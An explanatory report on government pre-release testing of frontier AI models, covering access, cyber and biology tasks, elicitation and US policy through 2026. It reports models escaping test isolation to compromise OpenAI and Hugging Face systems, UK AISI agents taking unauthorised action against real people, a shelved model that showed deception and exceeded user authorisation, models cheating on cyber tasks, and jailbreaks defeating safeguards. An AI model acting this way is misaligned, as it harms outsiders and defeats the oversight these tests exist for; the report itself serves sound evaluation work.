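# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and the change in US federal policy, 2025–2026

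## What does it mean for a government to evaluate an AI model before release?

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it to the public. Safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. These measures are training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. AI companies test their own models, and some governments now use their own staff to run pre-deployment tests too. The main American testing centre, CAISI, is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

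When a government tests an AI model, officials learn about the model, and the developer may too. Testing a model is not the same as approving it, and whether anyone has the power to act on the results differs from country to country.

### Frontier models

Government testers concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts a system as frontier if it trails the state of the art by no more than a year on a broad set of general capability tests. Under that definition, a model stops being frontier once newer models are more than a year ahead of it. Regulators could instead define the category by computing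 power or money spent, but Brundage and colleagues preferred capability because it bears more directly on risk.

The US government also uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Even the most capable model in biology would not be covered if its cyber capabilities fell below that threshold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Some safeguards are built into the model and others into the surrounding software, so a tester who receives only the model cannot test all the safeguards that will be in place when people use it.

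### From training to release

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network huge amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers alternate between training and testing at this stage until the results meet their specifications. They then add filters, tools and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan and carry out tasks over many steps.

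Government testing generally has to happen late in post-training or just after it, because developers don't set a finished model aside for inspection before release. If a government team tests an early version, further training may make the model more capable than the one it tested. A team that receives the final version three days before launch can test the model that will be released, but it has almost no time to do so, and the developer has almost no time to fix any problems the team finds.

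A model tested before release may already be in use, because developers can first use it inside the company. This is known as internal deployment, and some models may never be released more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about models at this stage. A rule that requires testing only at public launch would not cover a model that its developer uses only internally.

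Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed-weight ones. Users reach a closed-weight model through the developer's own service, so the developer can tighten a filter or withdraw access after launch. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained network), and anyone can download, run or alter the model. Users can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall the copies. Tests before release are therefore the last ones whose findings the developer can apply to every copy.

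Testing continues after launch. Developers keep updating their systems and connecting them to new tools, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a one-time assessment can quickly go out of date.

### Tests, audits and licences

Public debate often runs together several activities that have different objects and different consequences.

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might ask it to break into a practice computer network. They try to get its best performance by using good prompts, suitable tools, ample computing power and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. Safeguards interfere with this, because a model's refusal to write an attack program doesn't show whether it could write one. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST explains in the same announcement.

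In a safeguard test, testers leave the model's protections on and try to get past them. This is one form of red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, so testers try to measure how much effort a successful attack takes.

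Test results for a model's abilities or its safeguards don't mean much alone. Weak safeguards are a much bigger problem on a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon than on one with no dangerous abilities. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could give a novice this kind of help.

An audit examines the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor might check how much computing power a training run actually used, or read the minutes of the meeting that approved a launch. One reason to look this widely is that a model can do harm without being released to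 the public, for example if thieves copy it, and questioning the model cannot reveal who has access to the servers that store it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on information the company supplies to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge the upper two levels not yet feasible.

Governments can do audits themselves, but most American proposals give the job to private assessors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists several of these proposals, including a December 2025 Ohio bill that would offer assessors a voluntary state licence and a July 2026 federal bill that would have federally licensed assessors examine large frontier developers every six months. The licence in these bills applies to the assessor and does not permit or forbid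 the release of any model.

Licensing, in the controversial sense, is a rule that a developer may not release a model without government permission. It is also called preclearance, and most countries regulate new medicines this way. A test produces a finding, while licensing makes release depend on an official's decision. That decision may rest on tests, an audit or, in a badly designed system, paperwork alone.

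### How far a government can be involved

Governments can involve themselves in evaluating a model to different degrees, which an imaginary case can illustrate. Suppose a company plans to release a model called Heron on 1 June. The company's tests show that Heron can find unknown flaws in the software hospitals use and write working attacks on them. The company has built a filter that blocked such requests in its tests, but the company does not know that the filter fails when a user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces.

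**Receiving the developer's results.** At the lowest level, the company sends officials a report. They learn that Heron is dangerous in the wrong hands and that the company trusts its filter. They can warn hospitals, but they can't learn about the hole in the filter because the company hasn't found it. A law that requires disclosure may go no further than this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to report incidents but gives the state no authority over deployment.

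**Testing with the developer's consent.** Now the company lets a government team test Heron in early May, with and without the filter. The team finds the hole and tells the company, which can fix it, postpone the launch, or release Heron on 1 June regardless. Their agreement sets how long the team has and what it may publish. Voluntary testing can work. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by CAISI and its British counterpart that found safety issues, which the developers dealt with before release. But the company could have declined, and then nobody outside it would have known about the hole until somebody exploited it.

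**Testing under a legal duty.** Here the company breaks the law if it releases Heron untested. Neither it nor a less careful competitor can decline the test any longer. The duty covers only the test, so on 1 June the company may still release Heron with the hole unrepaired, knowing that the finding is on file. One bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would make pre-deployment evaluation compulsory for certain models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators. A law requiring tests could assign them to a government team, a private assessor or the developer itself. If the developer does the testing, officials might end up with little more than the report they received at the lowest degree.

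**Power to delay or forbid release.** Officials can now keep Heron off the market until the company repairs the filter. If the government has only a power to block, the company can release Heron on 1 June unless officials intervene in time. If the government requires a licence, the company must wait until officials approve the release. A slow or understaffed office therefore exposes the public to risk under a power to block, but holds up the company under licensing. In the United States, this degree of power exists only in proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require licences.

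This scale ranks legal power, which is a poor guide to how thorough the testing is. A compulsory regime could consist of a short checklist, while a developer that cooperates voluntarily may hand over a model with its safeguards removed and let officials test it in a classified facility. Both of these practices happen or can happen under CAISI's agreements.

### The main bodies, and the position in the United States

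The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its responsibilities include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

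The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, handles classified work. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It lists testing leading systems before public release among its main tasks. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

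As of December 2026, federal testing in the United States is voluntary. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. These partners are organisations that get a model early, chiefly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore cannot use those provisions to impose one, but Congress remains free to legislate.

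Testing is voluntary under American law, but companies face pressure to agree to it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the same administration required Anthropic, a leading American developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A company deciding whether to consent to testing therefore has to consider what else the government might do.

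## Why do governments want to test models themselves, and how strong is the case?

Officials who set up testing centres have mostly said they want to anticipate AI's capabilities and risks. When Britain founded its institute in 2023, ministers said its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". American officials also cite international competition and defence against cyberattacks. NIST expects its agreements to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". President Trump's June 2026 order, printed in the Federal Register, aims to harden public and private computer systems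 against attack. None of these stated purposes includes a power to stop a release.

Supporters of government testing make five main arguments. Some are reasons to test a model before release, while others are only reasons for officials to test models often. Together, they make a strong case for officials testing models for a few grave dangers, mainly cyberattacks and nuclear and biological weapons, but a weaker case for delaying every new model.

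### Developers know more and gain from release

A developer has the model, the training records and every test result, while officials see only what the developer shows them. The developer also earns money from a release, and much of the harm from a bad one falls on other people. The public therefore has reason to want a second opinion, even if companies are honest. Test results are often ambiguous, and a company that is losing customers to a rival has a motive to interpret them favorably.

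Companies do sometimes hold back a model, though. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that day that OpenAI's researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or tell them what work it had done. The Journal also reported that the model showed more deception than its predecessor, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

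OpenAI found a serious fault through its own tests and gave up a launch, which is evidence that commercial pressure does not always win. But OpenAI also chose the tests, set the standard for passing them and made the decision. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called the decision "great news" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He added that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying in scope.

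Outsiders also can't tell how often a company sees a similar result and launches anyway, because companies have little reason to announce it. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time, with AI executives due to meet Trump the next day (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It may have delayed the model out of caution alone, but a rival under less scrutiny might have released it.

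Government tests sometimes add to the company's own work, though critics can also object that they merely duplicate it. CAISI has said that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Officials add much less if they rerun tests the company has already done well, and they may miss things the company catches. The benchmark in Trump's order measures cyber capability, so it isn't designed to find the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

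### Some harm is permanent

Waiting for a model to cause harm and then punishing the developer works badly when nobody can undo the harm, as with an open-weight model that the developer can no longer withdraw.

Nobody has reliable figures for real models, but an invented example shows why testing is easier to justify when the developer can't correct a mistake after release. Suppose a month of testing costs a developer and its customers $50 million in delay. If a flaw in a closed-weight model would cause $200 million of damage before the developer withdrew it, the test is worth the wait only if it has at least a one-in-four chance of finding the flaw and getting it fixed. If the developer publishes the weights and the damage eventually reaches $10 billion, a one-in-200 chance is enough.

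National testing may miss the open-weight models that attackers use, because a foreign developer can publish a model without first letting the British or US government test it. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining legitimate security-testing software with "cheap, capable open models" or with access bought from illegal resellers.

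The NCSC's evidence shows that attackers can use models that aren't covered by any agreement between a government and a leading American company. It doesn't show that open models have caused irreversible disasters. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Governments can still test a foreign open-weight model once it is public. CAISI had examined Chinese models before its May 2026 agreements, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). This is too late to prevent the release, but officials can use the results to warn likely targets. If closed models are ahead of open ones, testing the best closed models may also show officials in advance what open models will be able to do.

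The Congressional Research Service warns that Trump's order could also leave gaps in coverage within the United States if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The argument from permanent harm is strongest for open-weight models, which national schemes have the most trouble covering.

### Some of the necessary knowledge is secret

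Suppose a model gives two answers about building a nuclear weapon. One repeats a textbook, while the other includes a detail that weapons scientists have kept secret for decades. A tester who doesn't know the secret can't tell which answer is dangerous. Most company staff aren't cleared to learn it, so officials can't send them the correct answers. The government must either run this test itself or give security clearance to the people who will.

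The argument is weaker for biology and cyberattacks, because biologists publish much of their work and private security firms know a great deal about how attackers operate. The government's advantage in these fields comes more from intelligence about particular groups, the methods they have tried and where they got stuck. CAISI draws on such knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies. In Britain, the NCSC and defence science agencies work closely with UK AISI, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

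Secret tests are hard for outsiders to check. Under Trump's order, the director of the NSA helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this arrangement leaves no outside expert to catch errors. The federation suggests that staff at federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could check the NSA's work without making it public. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers.

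Another worry is that officials who understand weapons may not understand AI. Wallich, a specialist interviewed for GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, argues that government capacity must grow faster because "the gap between capability and oversight is still widening". Governments can hire experts from AI companies, as the AI Security Institute has done with senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute also has priority access to leading models. The worry is therefore a reason to fund testing teams properly, though a government that can't recruit such people would do better to rely on someone else's tests.

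Developers also have reason to fear leaks. The Congressional Research Service says that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers, and that companies may face probing questions about their training data and model design. Trump's order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Officials can reduce the danger further by testing a model on the developer's computers without taking a copy, but they will still have a list of ways to misuse the model or defeat its safeguards, which would be valuable to a thief.

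### Defenders need time to patch

A model that can find flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. If defenders get the model first, they can find and fix some of the flaws before attackers look for them. This reason for early access applies even if the model itself has no fault, because the aim is to repair other people's software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes this case and calls the present a "defender's window". The company also supports stronger public institutions to carry out pre-deployment evaluations.

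There is good evidence that AI can speed up software repairs. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, pointed to major suppliers fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

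Defenders can also use government tests to judge how urgent their work is. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved UK AISI's hardest hacking test, a practice network with no planted flaws. The agency advised them to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports.

A head start helps defenders less if they can't use it. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A supplier may fix a flaw in a day, but a small hospital may take months to install the fix. Publishing the fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

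Early access to frontier models does the most good when it goes to the people who maintain widely used software, because one repair can protect many organisations. Trump's order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of cyber tools, but many of them will need help to use a frontier model well.

Somebody also has to choose who gets early access, which gives officials influence over a company's customers. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Such approval would go much further than giving defenders a few weeks' notice.

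### Governments want their own view of what is coming

Ministers have to decide on laws, budgets and defence plans before they know what next year's models can do. Developers' forecasts are useful, but developers have products to sell and regulations to influence. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that it was building scientific capability to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". A government that tests many models in the same way can also compare companies and measure trends, which no single developer is well placed to do.

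This is a good argument for having a testing team, but it doesn't require the team to test each model before release. According to the same announcement from late 2025, the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate the length grows by about 9 percent in a month, so officials who test a model four weeks later can still follow the overall trend closely. They miss much more if a company keeps a far more capable model in-house for half a year. Knowing about such a model early could change a government's plans, even if the company never releases it.

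### Harm can come before release

Some of the strongest evidence against relying on a test at release comes from inside the companies. During one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. A government test in the weeks before launch would have come too late for a model that caused harm during such evaluations.

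OpenAI also acted before release in the same period. On 18 August it disclosed that its upcoming model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well, but described the standard for shipping to users as "an extremely high bar". Her remark suggests that staff may still use a model that is too risky for the public.

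Release still creates dangers that internal use doesn't. Employees are few and the company can watch them, but the public includes criminals and people who will spend weeks trying to defeat a filter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly calls for different safeguards at each stage: containing models during research, testing their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against large-scale misuse after release.

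The objection is therefore a reason to test models earlier as well as at release. Trump's order partly supports this by letting developers ask officials whether a model still under development counts as covered. But the order ties the government's access to the period before a planned release to trusted partners, so a developer that plans no such release has no deadline for providing access. Earlier government testing would carry risks too, because a government team could also lose control of a model whose safeguards are off.

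### Delay and competition with China

The most common political objection is that testing would slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of his order on 21 May 2026, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that official review could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, accepted reviews but wanted them to take days or weeks.

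The harm from a delay depends on its length. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30. A 30-day wait would use up about a sixth of an American company's lead in released products if it were six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, and half if it were two months ahead. The company can keep training its next model during the wait, though it loses sales and whatever it would have learned from users. It can also shorten the wait by giving officials access to the model while it finishes its own tests.

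Carvao explains that China has required security assessments and registration for many public AI services since 2023. China's system is closely tied to censorship, so it isn't a model for American safety tests, but it weakens the claim that only American companies would face review before release if the US introduced it.

A company can plan around a 30-day delay, but an open-ended one is a bigger problem because officials could keep asking for a little longer or favour a competitor. Carvao supports narrow testing by experts and argues that Congress should set time limits and specify which risks the tests cover. Janet Vestal Kelly of Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative advocacy group, called government vetting "welcome news", so the dispute isn't simply between supporters and opponents of the administration.

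### Comparisons with medicines, aircraft and cars

Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, thinks it odd that anyone debated OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. He told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He is right that a company should hold back a product with a known and dangerous fault, but it doesn't follow that the government should be the one to look for the fault before release. American carmakers certify their own cars, and the regulator tests samples and can order recalls after the cars are on sale.

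Medicines are a better comparison for licensing, since a company needs official permission to sell a new one. But the company usually runs and pays for the trials, and officials examine the results. Aircraft regulators also rely on manufacturers. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Officials overseeing AI likewise need enough skill to check a company's work, whoever runs the tests.

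A frontier model differs from all of these products. A trial can measure how well a medicine works for its stated use, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and its developer may update it the week after a test. People also deliberately try to defeat a model's safeguards, which rarely happens with brakes. Medicine regulators have decades of experience judging how much evidence is enough, while officials testing AI have no settled standard for how hard a safeguard must be to defeat. These differences make a licence based on a single test harder to justify and strengthen the case for testing the same model again later.

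The Congressional Research Service describes Trump's order as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools, similar to lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military applications. Governments control exports of these goods because of who might buy them, even when the goods work perfectly. The dual-use comparison fits the concern about cyber capability better than a comparison with faulty brakes does. It fits open-weight models poorly, because customs officers can't stop downloads the way they can stop a shipment of lasers.

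## How does a government evaluator test an unreleased model?

A government evaluation starts with the developer's consent, because neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute can force a developer to hand over a model. The developer and the testers first agree on what access the testers will have. The testers then choose which dangers to look for, give the model tasks, compare its scores with those of people or other models, and tell the developer what they found. Much of this happens in private. The best public accounts cover two joint American and British tests from 2024, a British test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and American tests of Chinese models that anyone could already use.

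### Agreement and confidentiality

CAISI works under standing agreements with companies. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2024 and continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST says the agreements also cover joint research and testing after release. Its announcement gives no minimum testing time and no rule about what officials may publish.

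A company can refuse pre-release testing even if it has cooperated before. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic would not let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together.

Confidentiality protects both sides. The company is showing officials a product it hasn't launched, and the officials may be using questions that lose their value once they leak. If a test question reaches the internet, it can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then answer from memory. Some answers would also help an attacker. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the British institute reported using 47 cyber challenges, 32 of which it kept private, and it withheld its biology findings altogether. (US AISI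 was CAISI's name at the time.)

### What the testers receive

The simplest form of access is the interface that paying customers use. It suits tests of safeguards, because testers meet the same refusals and filters as the public, but it is poor for testing capabilities, because refusals can hide what the model knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Astra's results on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63% if its refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if they count as right ones. The expert benchmark is 80%, so a tester who meets those refusals can't tell whether the model matches the experts.

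Developers get round this by supplying versions with fewer safeguards. For the AI Security Institute's tests on practice networks, OpenAI disabled its cyber classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. For biology tests, it gave SecureBio, a non-profit research group, a "helpful-only" version of Astra and two versions with safeguards. SecureBio could then measure the model's knowledge of biology and, separately, how much of that knowledge a user could get with safeguards on.

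Testers may also ask to see the model's chain of thought, the long reasoning that current models write out before they answer. It can help testers distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one. Access varies by company. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the AI Security Institute, they could read the full reasoning of three Anthropic models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute did see Astra's raw reasoning in 2026. It had planned to use reasoning summaries to monitor its own cyber tests, but OpenAI's ordinary interface failed to return up to 80% of such summaries on long simulated cyberattacks.

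The fullest access is a copy of the weights, the model's parameters. Testers who have a copy can run the model on their own computers, keep the settings constant and repeat the test a year later. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. CAISI can do all of this with Chinese open-weight models. A company with a closed model has good reason not to share its weights, because they could be stolen.

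### What the tasks look like

The 2024 tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The Claude test also covered safeguards. The AI Security Institute has since added tests of whether a model will act against its instructions. Trump's June 2026 order adds a separate, classified benchmark for cyber capability.

Cyber tasks come in two sizes. In a narrow task, testers hide a string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated system, and the model has to find it by exploiting a flaw or taking a program apart, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains. A computer can score the attempt, because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. The AI Security Institute also checks the records of each attempt for cheating, since a model may reach the flag by a forbidden shortcut.

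The institute has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, and GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, passed 52.4%.

The larger tasks are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testers give the model a foothold in the network and count how many steps it completes. Nobody defends the network, easily detected attacks carry no penalty, and the designers put in a path that works. A model that finishes can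 attack a small, weakly defended network, but breaking into a bank would be much harder. UK AISI's hardest range has no planted flaws.

Biology and chemistry tests are more indirect, because no responsible tester will ask a model to help make a real pathogen. Testers measure the knowledge that such a project would need. They set multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, or ask the model to write an experimental protocol and compare its work with that of people with doctorates, as in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The model succeeds if it matches the answer key or the experts. A scientist may also question the model at length and judge the replies, which can expose errors that a multiple-choice test would miss. A high score does not show whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

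To test autonomous software work, evaluators give the model programming tools and a goal, then let it work without help until it finishes or runs out of steps. In one American test from 2024, the model had to make another AI model faster or more accurate. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant the largest improvement that people had achieved. The AI Security Institute also tests models on simplified versions of AI research and self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers), and on the more basic skills that self-replication requires.

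### Getting the model's best performance

A low score may reflect a weak model or a flawed test. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied in 2024 often made errors when it used software tools or formatted its output. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes how the testers adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from its errors. The testers warned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

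Extra software can also change a result. On most sets of biology questions, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below human experts. When the American testers gave either this model or its predecessor, Sonnet 3.5, bioinformatics programs to use, performance rose and sometimes exceeded that of the experts. Someone misusing the model could install similar programs, so the higher score is arguably the one that matters.

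Testers must also decide how much computing to let a model use, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time, so that old and new results are comparable. It acknowledges that this limit understates what frontier models can do. On The Last Ones it allows 100 million tokens, but a well-funded attacker would not have to stop there.

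Realistic conditions bring out more of a model's ability but also make the test more dangerous. The British institute gave models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters so they could work as a real attacker would. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that some of the agents (models working on their own with tools) had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute responded by building controls on when agents can reach the internet and introducing real-time monitoring to block malicious activity. OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to outside groups that run its riskier tests.

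### Comparing scores

A score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how others did on the same test. One possible comparison is the time human experts need for the same tasks. In the AI Security Institute's narrow cyber tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given the limit of 2.5 million tokens. This measure is easier to understand than a percentage score, but it applies only to tasks similar to those in the test.

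Evaluators can also compare an unreleased model with models already on sale. If it does no better than they do, releasing it probably adds little danger. But the comparison can't show that the existing models are safe, and each small increase in a long series could look harmless.

### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December. They ran separate tests and pooled the results. They compared the upgraded Claude with its previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and they compared o1 with all four of those models. Staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with the cyber part of the o1 test, and health and homeland security experts helped with the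 biology part.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

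Neither model appeared to be a major advance. The US AISI and UK AISI judged o1 largely on a par with its comparison models, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the others had. On the US AISI's biology questions, both models performed about as well as their comparison models.

The safeguard results for Claude were worse. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse, and most of them worked. The British testers added some of their own and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and that a developer may have protections they did not test.

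Small differences in the table may fall within the margin of error, and comparisons between the two tests are less reliable than comparisons within one. All four models compared with o1 had also been included in the earlier Claude test. Between the two tests, their best score at improving other AI models fell from 57% to 49%, while their best score on the apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 36% to 46%. Either the testers changed something in between or repeated runs gave different results.

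### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI tests Chinese models after their release, so it has no unreleased product to protect, and its reports on them explain its methods in more detail. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried out in April 2026 and published on 1 May, is the most detailed. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud computers with the settings that DeepSeek recommended. It first checked that its copy worked properly by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a public science test. It then ran nine benchmarks in five fields, including PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language.

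CAISI combined the results with a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

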